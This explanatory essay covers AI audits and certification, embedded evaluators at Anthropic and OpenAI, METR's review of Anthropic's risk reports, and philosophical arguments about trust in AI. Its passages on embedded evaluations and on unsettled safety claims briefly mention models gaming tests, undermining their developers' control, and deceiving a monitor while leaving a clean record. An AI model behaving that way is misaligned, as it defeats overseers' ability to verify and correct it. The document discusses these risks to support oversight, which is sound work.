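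Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to criticise specifications and to find cases in which two versions disagree. For the pump, it might find the case the engineers overlooked, in which a patient had taken a sedative at home. This would improve specifications, but people would still have to decide which cases count as harm and when to stop looking for more. Ammann expects that as AI takes over writing proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to examine these most carefully.

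## The case for independent audits and certification

If confidence in a pump controller that has been proved correct against its specification depends on that specification, somebody has to check whether the specification overlooked any patients. The company that sells the controller is poorly suited to this because its own engineers wrote the specification and it loses money if they find a fault. Supporters of independent auditing want competent outsiders to do the checking by reading the company's confidential records and questioning its staff, and then to publish their conclusions.

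In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for independent audits of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They say developers should not rely on assessing themselves, because close-knit teams tend to suppress doubts about shared work and commercial pressure can lead a safety team to narrow its tests or approve a release too early. An auditor can read the confidential material and publish only the conclusions. Publishing everything instead would reveal some details that help attackers and many others that only an expert could interpret. Government institutes in the UK and the US have already found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers then fixed.

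Audits could also change which companies succeed. A careful developer spends more on safety, but customers cannot distinguish it from a careless rival that makes the same promises and spends less. Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to help customers and insurers tell the two apart.

### Which claim each assessment supports

An audit is an examination by an independent party that ends in a stated conclusion. The claims it can support depend on what the auditor examined. An auditor who runs 5,000 reference scans through version 4.2 of the scan reader can support a test claim. One who reads the minutes of the maker's release meetings can support a claim about the company, such as that it finished testing each version before selling it. Auditors may also judge how the system will behave in use, but other experts might reach a different judgement.

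A product certificate states that a product meets a published standard. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, certifies consumer products, and manufacturers pay for its mark because some buyers avoid products without one. A certificate for the scan reader would be evidence that a particular version passed the standard's tests. The number of errors a hospital should then expect depends on how good the tests are.

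Management-system certification supports a claim about how an organisation is run, so it does not establish any of the four kinds of claim about a model. The main standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It requires a company to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its systems, audit itself internally and correct the problems it finds. An outside body usually grants the certificate for three years and checks the company every year. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so the maker of System B, which misreads one scan in 50, could in principle earn a certificate if it had recorded that rate, assessed the risk and followed its own procedures for dealing with it.

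The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company sells a "high-risk" system. The provider must show that the system meets legal requirements on matters such as training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. For most of the uses the Act lists, including screening job applicants, the provider carries out this assessment alone. Diagnostic software generally needs an independent examiner, known as a notified body, because EU law on medical devices already requires one. After the assessment, the provider signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial change. The mark therefore supports the claim that a system met the legal requirements when it was assessed, though the provider may have done the assessment itself.

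These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone it to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, but these do not include a conformity assessment.

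### Auditing the company as well as the model

An auditor can assess one model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company that made it, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. The easiest way to make this error is to examine only the company's best-behaved product. A developer may have a public model, a version tuned for one customer and an internal version with wider permissions, and a favorable audit of the public model gives little information about the internal one.

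An audit can also become out of date while the weights stay the same, for example when an engineer relaxes a filter. Components that are safe separately can be unsafe when combined, so a model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat may still contribute to harm inside an agent that chains many actions together. If a company protects its public service well but its weights badly, a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters that the auditor tested.

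Cryptographic evidence about the public model would not expose most of these errors. FlashProve could show that the advertised weights produced every public reply even if the main risk came from an internal model that no customer used. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to study a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. If employees say in interviews that managers often waive the safety checks, the auditor has reason to doubt the paperwork.

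### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor who spends three weeks with one model cannot learn as much as a team that spends three years inside the company, but the public may treat both audits as equivalent. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an auditor accepted without verification.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with its written reasoning; a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
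| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or longer | Some access to model internals; samples of training logs; safety documents; interviews across the company | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and detailed logs; authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; full access for several audit teams; inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year |

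At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This kind of audit can catch dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring conflicts between a company's policies and its documents. It can miss abilities that only a skilled tester could draw out, and because the auditor accepts most of what the company says, it can also miss anything the company hides. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did an early audit of this kind when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks.

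AAL-2 relies more on direct evidence. The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, reads the records of its decisions and asks staff whether practice matches policy. These checks can expose carelessness or a favourable selection of results. The auditor might report that it reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model. It also compares statistical patterns in the answers of the audited model and the public one to check that the two models are the same. Brundage and colleagues call these patterns "signatures", but they are unrelated to digital signatures. The comparison resembles the statistical tests that exposed altered Llama endpoints.

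An AAL-2 audit can still miss problems in the parts it does not sample. Suppose a company made 50 release decisions last year and broke its own rules in three of them. An auditor who checks ten decisions at random has about an even chance of missing all three. If the company picks the ten, it can leave out all three.

AAL-3 is meant to catch most concealment. The auditor watches major decisions as the company makes them, and someone other than the company has to fund the audit. An auditor at this level could state that the company's computing records rule out a secret training run above an agreed size.

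The auditor adds up what the company's chips did. A company with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Suppose its logs account for 6.9 million of them, and repairs and idle time account for another 100,000. The remaining 200,000 would be enough to run 1,000 chips for more than eight days, so the auditor asks how the company used them.

AAL-4 is for cases where the company, or a government behind it, may be trying hard to cheat. Brundage and colleagues have in mind an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety. Auditors might conclude that hardware attestations and cryptographic logs confirm compliance with limits on training for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion. They should be able to detect fairly small hidden training runs and secret copies of a model without its safeguards. They could still miss a completely new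 method of evasion or an unknown flaw in a well-studied cryptographic algorithm.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 very difficult at best, though they thought heavy investment might make both possible in 2027. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for the most capable models and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies.

### Why cryptography enters at the higher levels

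Cryptographic records appear only at AAL-3 and AAL-4. At the two lower levels, auditors look mainly for mistakes and assume that the company is not deceiving them. An honest company's ordinary log contains the same information as a signed one, so signing it would add expense but little information for the auditor.

A dishonest company could rewrite an ordinary log before an audit. To prevent this, the logging software can include a hash of the previous entry in each new entry, and the company can give the auditor the latest hash every day. If the company later deletes a training run from last month's log, the hashes will no longer match. At AAL-3, a proof of training could also connect a log entry to the model the run produced.

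But the company could have written a false entry in the first place. At AAL-4, the chips attest to what they ran, which makes it harder for an employee to invent an entry. Someone might also have tampered with the chips, so auditors take apart a sample, which destroys those chips.

Chips in a building that the auditors do not know about would leave no trace in these records. AAL-4 therefore includes measures such as unannounced inspections and rewards for employees who report undisclosed computing hardware. It also requires several audit teams that share no equipment or suppliers, in case one team is dishonest or someone has compromised its tools. Cryptography makes the company's records hard to falsify, while inspectors and whistleblowers help establish whether the records are complete.

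### Embedded assessors

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst risks could arise during that time. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work against their developers, cites a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

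In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so it would let outsiders examine the evidence and report on it. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information from their reports, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) points out that it cannot veto the reports.

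METR had worked under weaker terms before. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that they had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the report and that the company could have blocked their review from being published. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But when a company has a veto, the public cannot know whether it would have allowed a harsher review.

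OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of their assessments differ. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own alignment or the company's control over them. The team will look at training, testing and internal use, and OpenAI has agreed that the team may publicly explain the limits of its work.

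In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce details the terms of its six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. From early December, Transluce's staff can query a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected tests and a large number of transcripts. OpenAI had to approve each member of the team, and it decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused.

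The agreement lets OpenAI ask for the removal of confidential material and forbids Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research worries most about these models, so the public report will leave out some of the most important evidence. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Chief executive Sam Altman had said that outside evaluators would get "employee level" access, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees that the programme falls short of the promise, but welcomes the pilots because the assessors are credible and OpenAI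 admitted them voluntarily.

The Transluce pilot resembles an AAL-1 audit in its six-week length and narrow subject. METR's access at Anthropic goes further, but both arrangements are voluntary. None of the published terms relies on hashes or attestations to check what the company shows its assessors.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report considered how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for that speedup. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company reaches the threshold if it sees, or expects to see, its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the cause.

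The public version of Anthropic's report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, which was less certain, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

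Cryptography would not have revealed this problem. A digital signature on the public report could have shown that Anthropic wrote it. The indicator was 1.97, so a zero-knowledge proof could have shown that it was below 2 without disclosing any confidential data. Readers would still have thought the threshold was further off than it was. It took someone who knew both the figure and why people cared about it to notice that the wording understated the acceleration.

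METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from its models in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). In the week METR published this estimate, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company had probably crossed it already.

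METR (2026) exercised similar judgement in an earlier review. It found that when Anthropic surveyed its staff about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, the company had counted a missing response as a "no". A proof that a program had tallied the answers correctly would not have revealed this problem if the program followed the same rule. METR also criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's claim of very low risk. It still agreed with the claim, partly because its own tests of the model supported it.

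Outsiders have limited means of checking METR's judgement. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its staff were uncertain how to combine them.

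Cryptography could help a little here. METR could publish a cryptographic commitment to the full report. If Anthropic ever allowed the report's release, anyone could then check that it hadn't been edited since the commitment was published. Readers today would still have to rely on METR.

### Conflicts of interest

In many industries, companies pay their own auditors. An auditor that earns half its income from one client risks losing that income if it publishes an unfavorable report. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose accounting frauds continued for years under professional auditors, as warnings about audit firms that depend on a few large clients. They also mention the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice after regulators had left much of the certification work to Boeing.

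The proposed remedies for auditors' conflicts of interest become stricter as the assurance level rises. At AAL-1, auditors only have to disclose conflicts. At AAL-2, they must also have several sources of income and wait before moving between an audit firm and an AI company. From AAL-3 onwards, the company they audit may not pay them. Some current assessors already meet part of this standard. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI supplies the computing power and the workspace.

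Social ties, as well as money, can influence an auditor. Gyges (2026) answers "No" to the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Those rules generally treat it as a conflict if an auditor has lived with or dated the people under audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it had granted.

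METR's November report, which appeared after Gyges wrote, is good evidence that METR will publish findings a company might dislike, but it does not address the point about authority. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, he compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. A bank cannot remove its supervisors because the law put them there, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement, although doing so after a critical report would attract attention.

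The companies also influence when findings appear. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it mostly helps the company when the finding is that the company has misdescribed its own progress.

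### Findings that go out of date

A company might change its model the day after an audit ends, so Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to list the conditions under which it remains valid, and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as safety culture once or twice a year. A new release or a serious accident would trigger a further review, and software would continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as filter settings.

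In Attestable Audits, protected hardware attaches an audit result to each answer. This procedure already detects a changed model automatically, which is useful even when the auditor trusts the company. It cannot detect that managers have become careless, so slower reviews are still necessary.

Certification bodies do not always carry out the reviews they promise. The American company TRUSTe gave websites a seal certifying that they respected their visitors' privacy, and promised to check them again every year. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer law, charged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and 2013, while the websites kept displaying the seal.

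### Checklists and privacy seals

Certificates can also be worth little from the start. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman used data from 2006 to compare websites that had a TRUSTe privacy seal with the other sites on a large list. He identified untrustworthy sites using results from SiteAdvisor, a service whose automated programs visited sites, downloaded their software and gave them email addresses, then recorded which ones spread spyware or sent spam.

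Of the sites with the TRUSTe seal, 5.4 percent were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the others. The odds that a site was trustworthy were about 17.5 to 1 with the seal and 39 to 1 without it. The seal therefore multiplied the odds by about 0.45, so visitors should have trusted a site less after seeing it. In the earlier example of scan readers, by contrast, passing an audit multiplied the odds that a product was safe by at least 2.

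Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. A dubious site has a stronger reason to apply for a seal than a well-known shop, which customers already trust. A strict certifier would turn the dubious sites away, but TRUSTe's requirements were easy to meet, and it earned its fees from the sites it approved. The Better Business Bureau, an American business association, ran a stricter programme, and sites with its seal were slightly more trustworthy than average.

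AI certification could fail in the same way. If certification is voluntary and the standard mainly requires companies to produce documents, an unknown maker of a poor scan reader may be the most eager to apply. Compulsory schemes like the EU's have the advantage of removing this self-selection, because every maker must undergo the same assessment, but making a lenient assessment compulsory would not make it stricter.

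To keep audits from turning into checklists, Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own tests and follow up anything suspicious. The approach comes from penetration testing, in which a company hires security experts to break into its systems. The testers look for weaknesses that nobody listed in advance and often combine several small ones. The method depends heavily on the testers' skill, and results from different teams are hard to compare. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an independent body to check the auditors, similar to the one that oversees company auditors in the United States.

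### Whether there is anything to audit yet

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, considers auditing valuable but thinks much of the talk about it is premature. An accountant can check a company's revenue because accountants have agreed on what revenue means and how to measure it. AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model may score well on existing tests because its training taught it to game them. If researchers cannot see the evidence behind an auditor's opinion, they will also find it harder to develop better methods.

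Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, and that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify each one and publish the results. A company might claim, for example, that its monitoring software covers every internal use of a model. An evaluator with enough access could test this by looking for uses the software missed. A claim that the model would never try to deceive the monitor is much harder to test, because a model that successfully deceived it would leave the same clean record as an honest one.

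## The case that trust belongs to people and institutions, not machines

Asking whether a model is honest treats it as something that could betray its users. Some philosophers consider this a mistake, whatever an audit finds. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI". One of its members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the idea "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) defends the term, but explains that critics like Metzinger think AI systems are neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, much as a number has no colour.

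If the critics are right, no evidence could show that an AI scan reader deserves trust, only that a hospital can rely on it or that its makers deserve trust.

### Relying on someone without trusting them

The modern debate goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier, who in 1986 described trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". In her best-known example, which Viehoff (2023) discusses in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, Immanuel Kant took his daily walk so punctually that the people of Königsberg could tell the time by it. If he had stayed at home one afternoon, a neighbour might have missed an appointment, but Kant would not have betrayed anyone, because he had never agreed to keep time for them.

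Ryan repeats an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal penalties. Staff who know this can rely on his behaviour as long as the penalties exist, but they do not trust him.

A provider that serves the advertised model only because customers can check the proofs is in the same position as this employer. Its motive doesn't affect a reply that comes with a valid proof, but it matters a great deal for anything the proofs don't cover, such as whether the provider keeps a copy of the question. A provider that behaves well only when it is observed has no reason to behave well where customers can't check.

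### Ryan's argument

Ryan compares three philosophical accounts of trust to see whether AI fits any of them. In all three, people who trust someone feel confident that the other party will do something, believe that they can do it, and are vulnerable if it does not happen.

On the rational account, trusting someone means only weighing the evidence and predicting that they will perform, whatever their reasons. The affective account adds goodwill, as when a friend keeps a secret out of concern for the person who told it, knowing that this person is counting on them. The normative account adds an obligation to perform, so others can rightly blame the trusted party if they don't.

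| Requirement | Rational | Affective | Normative | Can AI meet it, in Ryan's view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Competence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vulnerability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Possible betrayal | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Motive | None | Goodwill | Commitment | No |

The argument then runs as follows:

1. AI fails the affective account. Engineers can program a system to produce caring replies, but it feels nothing, so the thought that someone is counting on it cannot move it.
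2. AI fails the normative account. A trusted party must understand what others expect, decide freely whether to do it, and answer for the decision. Someone who has promised to keep a friend's secret should still go to the police if the secret is a kidnapping. Ryan holds that AI cannot bear this kind of responsibility.
3. AI meets the rational account, but that account describes reliance. It would imply that Potter's employees trust their employer, since they can predict his behaviour. It also fits badly with cases in which people trust someone whose record is poor, as when former enemies sign a peace treaty.
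4. AI can therefore be reliable, but only people and organisations can be trustworthy.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the rational account describes mere reliance, which will not persuade anyone who already uses "trust" to mean a well-founded prediction. Ryan also has a practical reason for the distinction that does not depend on settling the definition. If a self-driving car crashes because of a software fault, the manufacturer should not be able to excuse itself by pointing out that the car makes its own decisions. Calling the car trustworthy makes this excuse easier. Ryan draws the same distinction in large systems where people and software work together. Someone who buys a camera on eBay relies on the website and its algorithms, but trusts the company and its staff to prevent fraud.

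### Whether a machine can respond to trust

*(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by asking what trust is for. It argues that trust helps people cope with being vulnerable to one another because the trusted party can respond to it. For example, a babysitter who knows that the parents are depending on her may take extra care. On this account, animals and institutions could also respond to trust, but narrow AI, meaning a system built for specific tasks, could not. People should therefore place their trust in those who can respond to it and be held responsible.

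A scan reader fits this description, since it processes a scan the same way whether or not anyone is depending on the result. Ryan's argument concerns narrow AI, and today's language models fit the description less clearly. If a user tells a chatbot that a decision about her mother's treatment depends on its answer, it may well reply more cautiously. Ryan could object that the chatbot feels nothing, but a hospital, as an institution, feels nothing either. But a hospital has managers who can change its practices and a legal duty to compensate the patients it harms. The chatbot has neither, even if it replies more cautiously. The argument is therefore more convincing when it rests on responsibility than on responsiveness alone.

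### Obligations without goodwill

Simion and Kelp reply that people often trust others without knowing anything about their psychology. They base a machine's obligations on its function, which can come from its designer's intentions or from a history of success. A knife is for cutting because its maker wanted it to cut, and because earlier knives cut well, so people kept making them. If the two conflict, the history takes priority. Hospitals use cancer detectors because earlier ones found tumours, so a detector that misses simple tumours fails in its obligations even if it works as designed.

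Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, accepts that a machine can have obligations in this sense, just as a heart ought to pump blood, but doubts that the account works for most AI. The function of YouTube's recommendation system is to keep people watching, and researchers have linked it to the spread of conspiracy videos. If every function counts, the system is highly trustworthy as long as people keep watching, which Carter considers unacceptable. Simion and Kelp could instead count only functions that involve representing the world accurately, such as finding tumours or recognising faces. YouTube's system would then not count as trustworthy, but neither would AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system that writes useful computer programs and does not seem to deserve the same verdict.

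The difficulty probably arises because a product's function can serve its owner at the user's expense. This conflict doesn't appear in the case of the cancer detector because a hospital and its patients both want tumours found. Simion and Kelp could count only the obligations owed to the person who relies on the machine, but they would then have to explain who has those obligations. The obvious candidate is the company, which would return them to Ryan's position.

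Zanotti and colleagues defend the term "trustworthy AI" in another way. They agree that AI has no goodwill, but argue that "reliable" leaves out things people rightly want from it. A system that detects skin cancer may match or outperform doctors in tests and still do badly on dark skin, because its training photographs showed mostly light skin. Its answers may be impossible to explain, and it may be unclear who is responsible for a wrong one. They propose a separate concept of trust for AI. Like trust between people, it starts with reliability, adds an ethical requirement, and helps people act when they cannot remove a risk. For AI, the ethical requirement is fairness, transparency and human oversight instead of goodwill.

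This avoids Metzinger's objection only by giving "trustworthy" a new meaning, and a patient who sees the word on a product may still have the old meaning in mind. Some of the missing qualities are matters of reliability. A detector that misses cancers on dark skin is unreliable for patients with dark skin, and separate error rates for each group would show this. Others, such as human oversight, are the responsibility of the people who run the system.

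Viehoff objects that if machines are not the kind of thing people can trust, as the critics claim, people cannot distrust them either. Calling a machine "unreliable" is a poor substitute for distrusting it, since a system that steers viewers towards conspiracy videos may do so very reliably. A critic can answer that viewers should distrust YouTube, the company. That answer works when the company is known, but less well when someone meets an anonymous chatbot and can judge it only by its behaviour.

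### Trust in a stated contract

Jacovi and Miller (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that all trust in AI is trust that the system will keep a particular "contract", and that nobody can usefully discuss that trust until the contract is explicit. The contract might be that a model reads chest scans accurately, or that it does not discriminate by race. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract.

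They illustrate this with a model that performs no better than chance overall but is right more often in some cases than in others. Suppose the model reads equal numbers of scans from a new machine and an old one, and is right on 90 percent of the new machine's scans and 10 percent of the old one's. Its overall accuracy is 50 percent. Once the radiologists learn the pattern, they can sensibly rely on the model for scans from the new machine.

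Trust is warranted, in their terms, if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Trust that comes from a polished screen layout is unwarranted, even if the program is excellent. To tell which kind people have, researchers can measure their trust, secretly make the system better or worse, and measure their trust again. If the trust was warranted, it should change.

A hospital could apply this test to cryptographic evidence. Imagine that a scan reader displays the word "verified" beside each reading, because each one comes with a proof of which model produced it. The hospital replaces the model with a less accurate one and gives the new model equally valid proofs. If the radiologists trust the readings as much as before, even after seeing many of them, their trust in its accuracy was unwarranted. For the contract "this is the model we say it is", the same proofs would be an excellent reason for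 trust. (The experiment would be hard to run well. Jacovi and Miller hold that trust exists only where people perceive a risk, and a trial that is safe for patients removes most of it.)

Evidence about accuracy has to come from elsewhere. Jacovi and Miller list expert opinion, performance in actual use, and test sets, and conclude that trust based on such evidence is really trust in the evaluation method. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe a related theory called computational reliabilism. Under this theory, people can be justified in believing an algorithm's output without understanding how the algorithm works, if the process that produced the output usually gives good results. Signs of a good process include technical tests, sound scientific practice and open debate among experts.

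Durán and Pozzi give the example of a system from the company BenevolentAI that identified the drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team then advised caution for those patients. A proof that the system had computed its suggestion correctly would have added nothing to this exchange. Durán and Pozzi also note a weakness of the theory, which is that a system that tells one cancer patient they are healthy still counts as reliable if it is usually right.

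### If the outcome is guaranteed

O'Neill, who remarked that proofs remove the need for trust, also writes in a book quoted by Ryan that trust is "redundant when action or outcomes are guaranteed". Jacovi and Miller's definition implies the same, because a guaranteed outcome involves no risk. Perfect proof would therefore replace trust in an AI system rather than support it, just as a customer who counts the change at the till no longer has to trust the cashier about the amount.

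In practice a proof guarantees only part of the outcome, and its value then depends on how much of the risk lies in that part. Suppose a hospital sends 20,000 scans a year to a supplier. The current version of the scan reader misreads one scan in 10,000, while an older, cheaper version misreads one in 100. The hospital thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the supplier will secretly use the older version all year. The expected number of misreadings is

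0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 200 = 11.9

If every reading comes with a proof that the current version produced it, the expected number falls to 2. The proof removes about five sixths of the expected harm.

Now suppose the current version misreads one scan in 50 and the older one misreads one in 40. The expected number of misreadings is 0.95 × 400 + 0.05 × 500 = 405 without proofs and 400 with them. The cryptography is as good as before, but almost all of the risk lies in the model's accuracy, which the proof does not cover.

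The hospital depends on whoever measured the error rate for the misreadings that remain in either case. A partial guarantee can make trust easier to place, since the hospital can focus its questions on the test. It can also do harm if people conclude that they no longer need to ask questions.

*Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) treats trust as a matter of degree instead of an alternative to reliance. Whenever people rely on a system, they trust it to some extent, and they trust it more if they spend less effort monitoring it or become more confident in it. In Ferrario's example, Bob, a lung specialist, uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. He follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, but before each decision he studies the documentation and interrupts colleagues for second opinions. His colleagues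 use the system just as well with much less effort, so they trust it more.

Baier later wrote, similarly, that trusting people means letting them work with few audits, and that adding more audits replaces trust with supervision. In this sense, a hospital that demanded a proof for every reading would be showing its supplier less trust.

Ferrario's measure gives a stranger result if the proofs take little effort, because it counts the effort spent on monitoring. A hospital whose software checked every reading in the background could score as highly trusting, even though it never took the supplier's word for anything. However, it matters little to a hospital whether this counts as trust. Bob's method protects patients but wastes his time, and an automatic check of the model's identity would remove one of his worries. He would still need a way to recognise the X-rays that the system gets wrong.

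### The company behind the system

Schneier distinguishes interpersonal trust, which people place in friends because of their character, from social trust, which lets people deal with strangers. Someone who needs a package taken across town can rely on a friend's morals and reputation, or pay the post office and rely on laws and security technologies. Only social trust can support a worldwide delivery service. Uber passengers similarly get into strangers' cars because the company tracks the journey and drivers and passengers rate each other.

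People confuse the two kinds of trust, and Schneier expects AI to make the confusion worse. A chatbot sounds like a friend and may have intimate details about its user, but it is a service that a company runs for profit. Schneier calls such services "double agents". If a chatbot recommends a hotel, the user cannot easily tell whether the hotel was the best choice or paid the chatbot's owner. A proof that the advertised model wrote the recommendation would not help, because the owner may have trained that model to favour the hotel.

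Schneier does not share Ryan's objection to the phrase "trustworthy AI", but he agrees that responsibility lies with people. He argues that because people build, train and control AI systems, laws should bind those people and their companies, with penalties large enough to affect their behaviour. He criticises the European Union's AI Act for regulating the AI instead of the humans behind it. This criticism seems too harsh, since the Act places its duties on the companies that provide or use AI systems.

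In this view, cryptographic evidence is one of the security technologies that support social trust. It is useful to the law because a rule that a supplier must serve the version a regulator approved is hard to enforce if nobody can tell which version is running. It also needs the law, because a failed check achieves little unless someone can refuse the product, claim compensation or impose a fine.

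*On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability* (Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise between this view and the everyday use of the word "trust". It attributes trustworthiness to a network of relations that includes the AI and the people around it, rather than to the AI alone. This explains how the same scan-reading AI can deserve confidence in a hospital where radiologists review doubtful cases but not in one that has dismissed its radiologists.

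Heavy use of a system does not show that people trust it. Everett, Claessens and colleagues, in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, separate trust from trusting behaviour. Schneier notes that people sometimes have no choice. They depend on the local police because there is no other force to call. A patient whose only nearby hospital uses an AI scan reader is in much the same position.

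### What users thought the padlock meant

The web browser's padlock is the most widely used cryptographic sign of trust so far, and most people misunderstood it. It meant that the connection to the website was encrypted, so others on the network could not read or alter the data sent over it, but the site's owner could still be dishonest. Anyone who controls a web address can get the necessary certificate for free within minutes, including a criminal who has built a copy of a bank's website.

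Google reported in 2023 that only 11 percent of participants in its 2021 study correctly understood the precise meaning of the browser's padlock icon. It added that nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, used encryption and therefore displayed the padlock too. That September, Google replaced the padlock in Chrome with a neutral settings icon.

Browsers had also tried displaying a company's legal name beside its site's address if the company paid for a stricter identity check. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc. in Kentucky and obtained a certificate in that name, although he had no connection to the well-known payments company Stripe. The name on the certificate was accurate, but it would have misled almost anyone. When Google's researchers later hid such names from some Chrome users, they found no sign that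 people behaved differently. Chrome moved the names out of the address bar in 2019.

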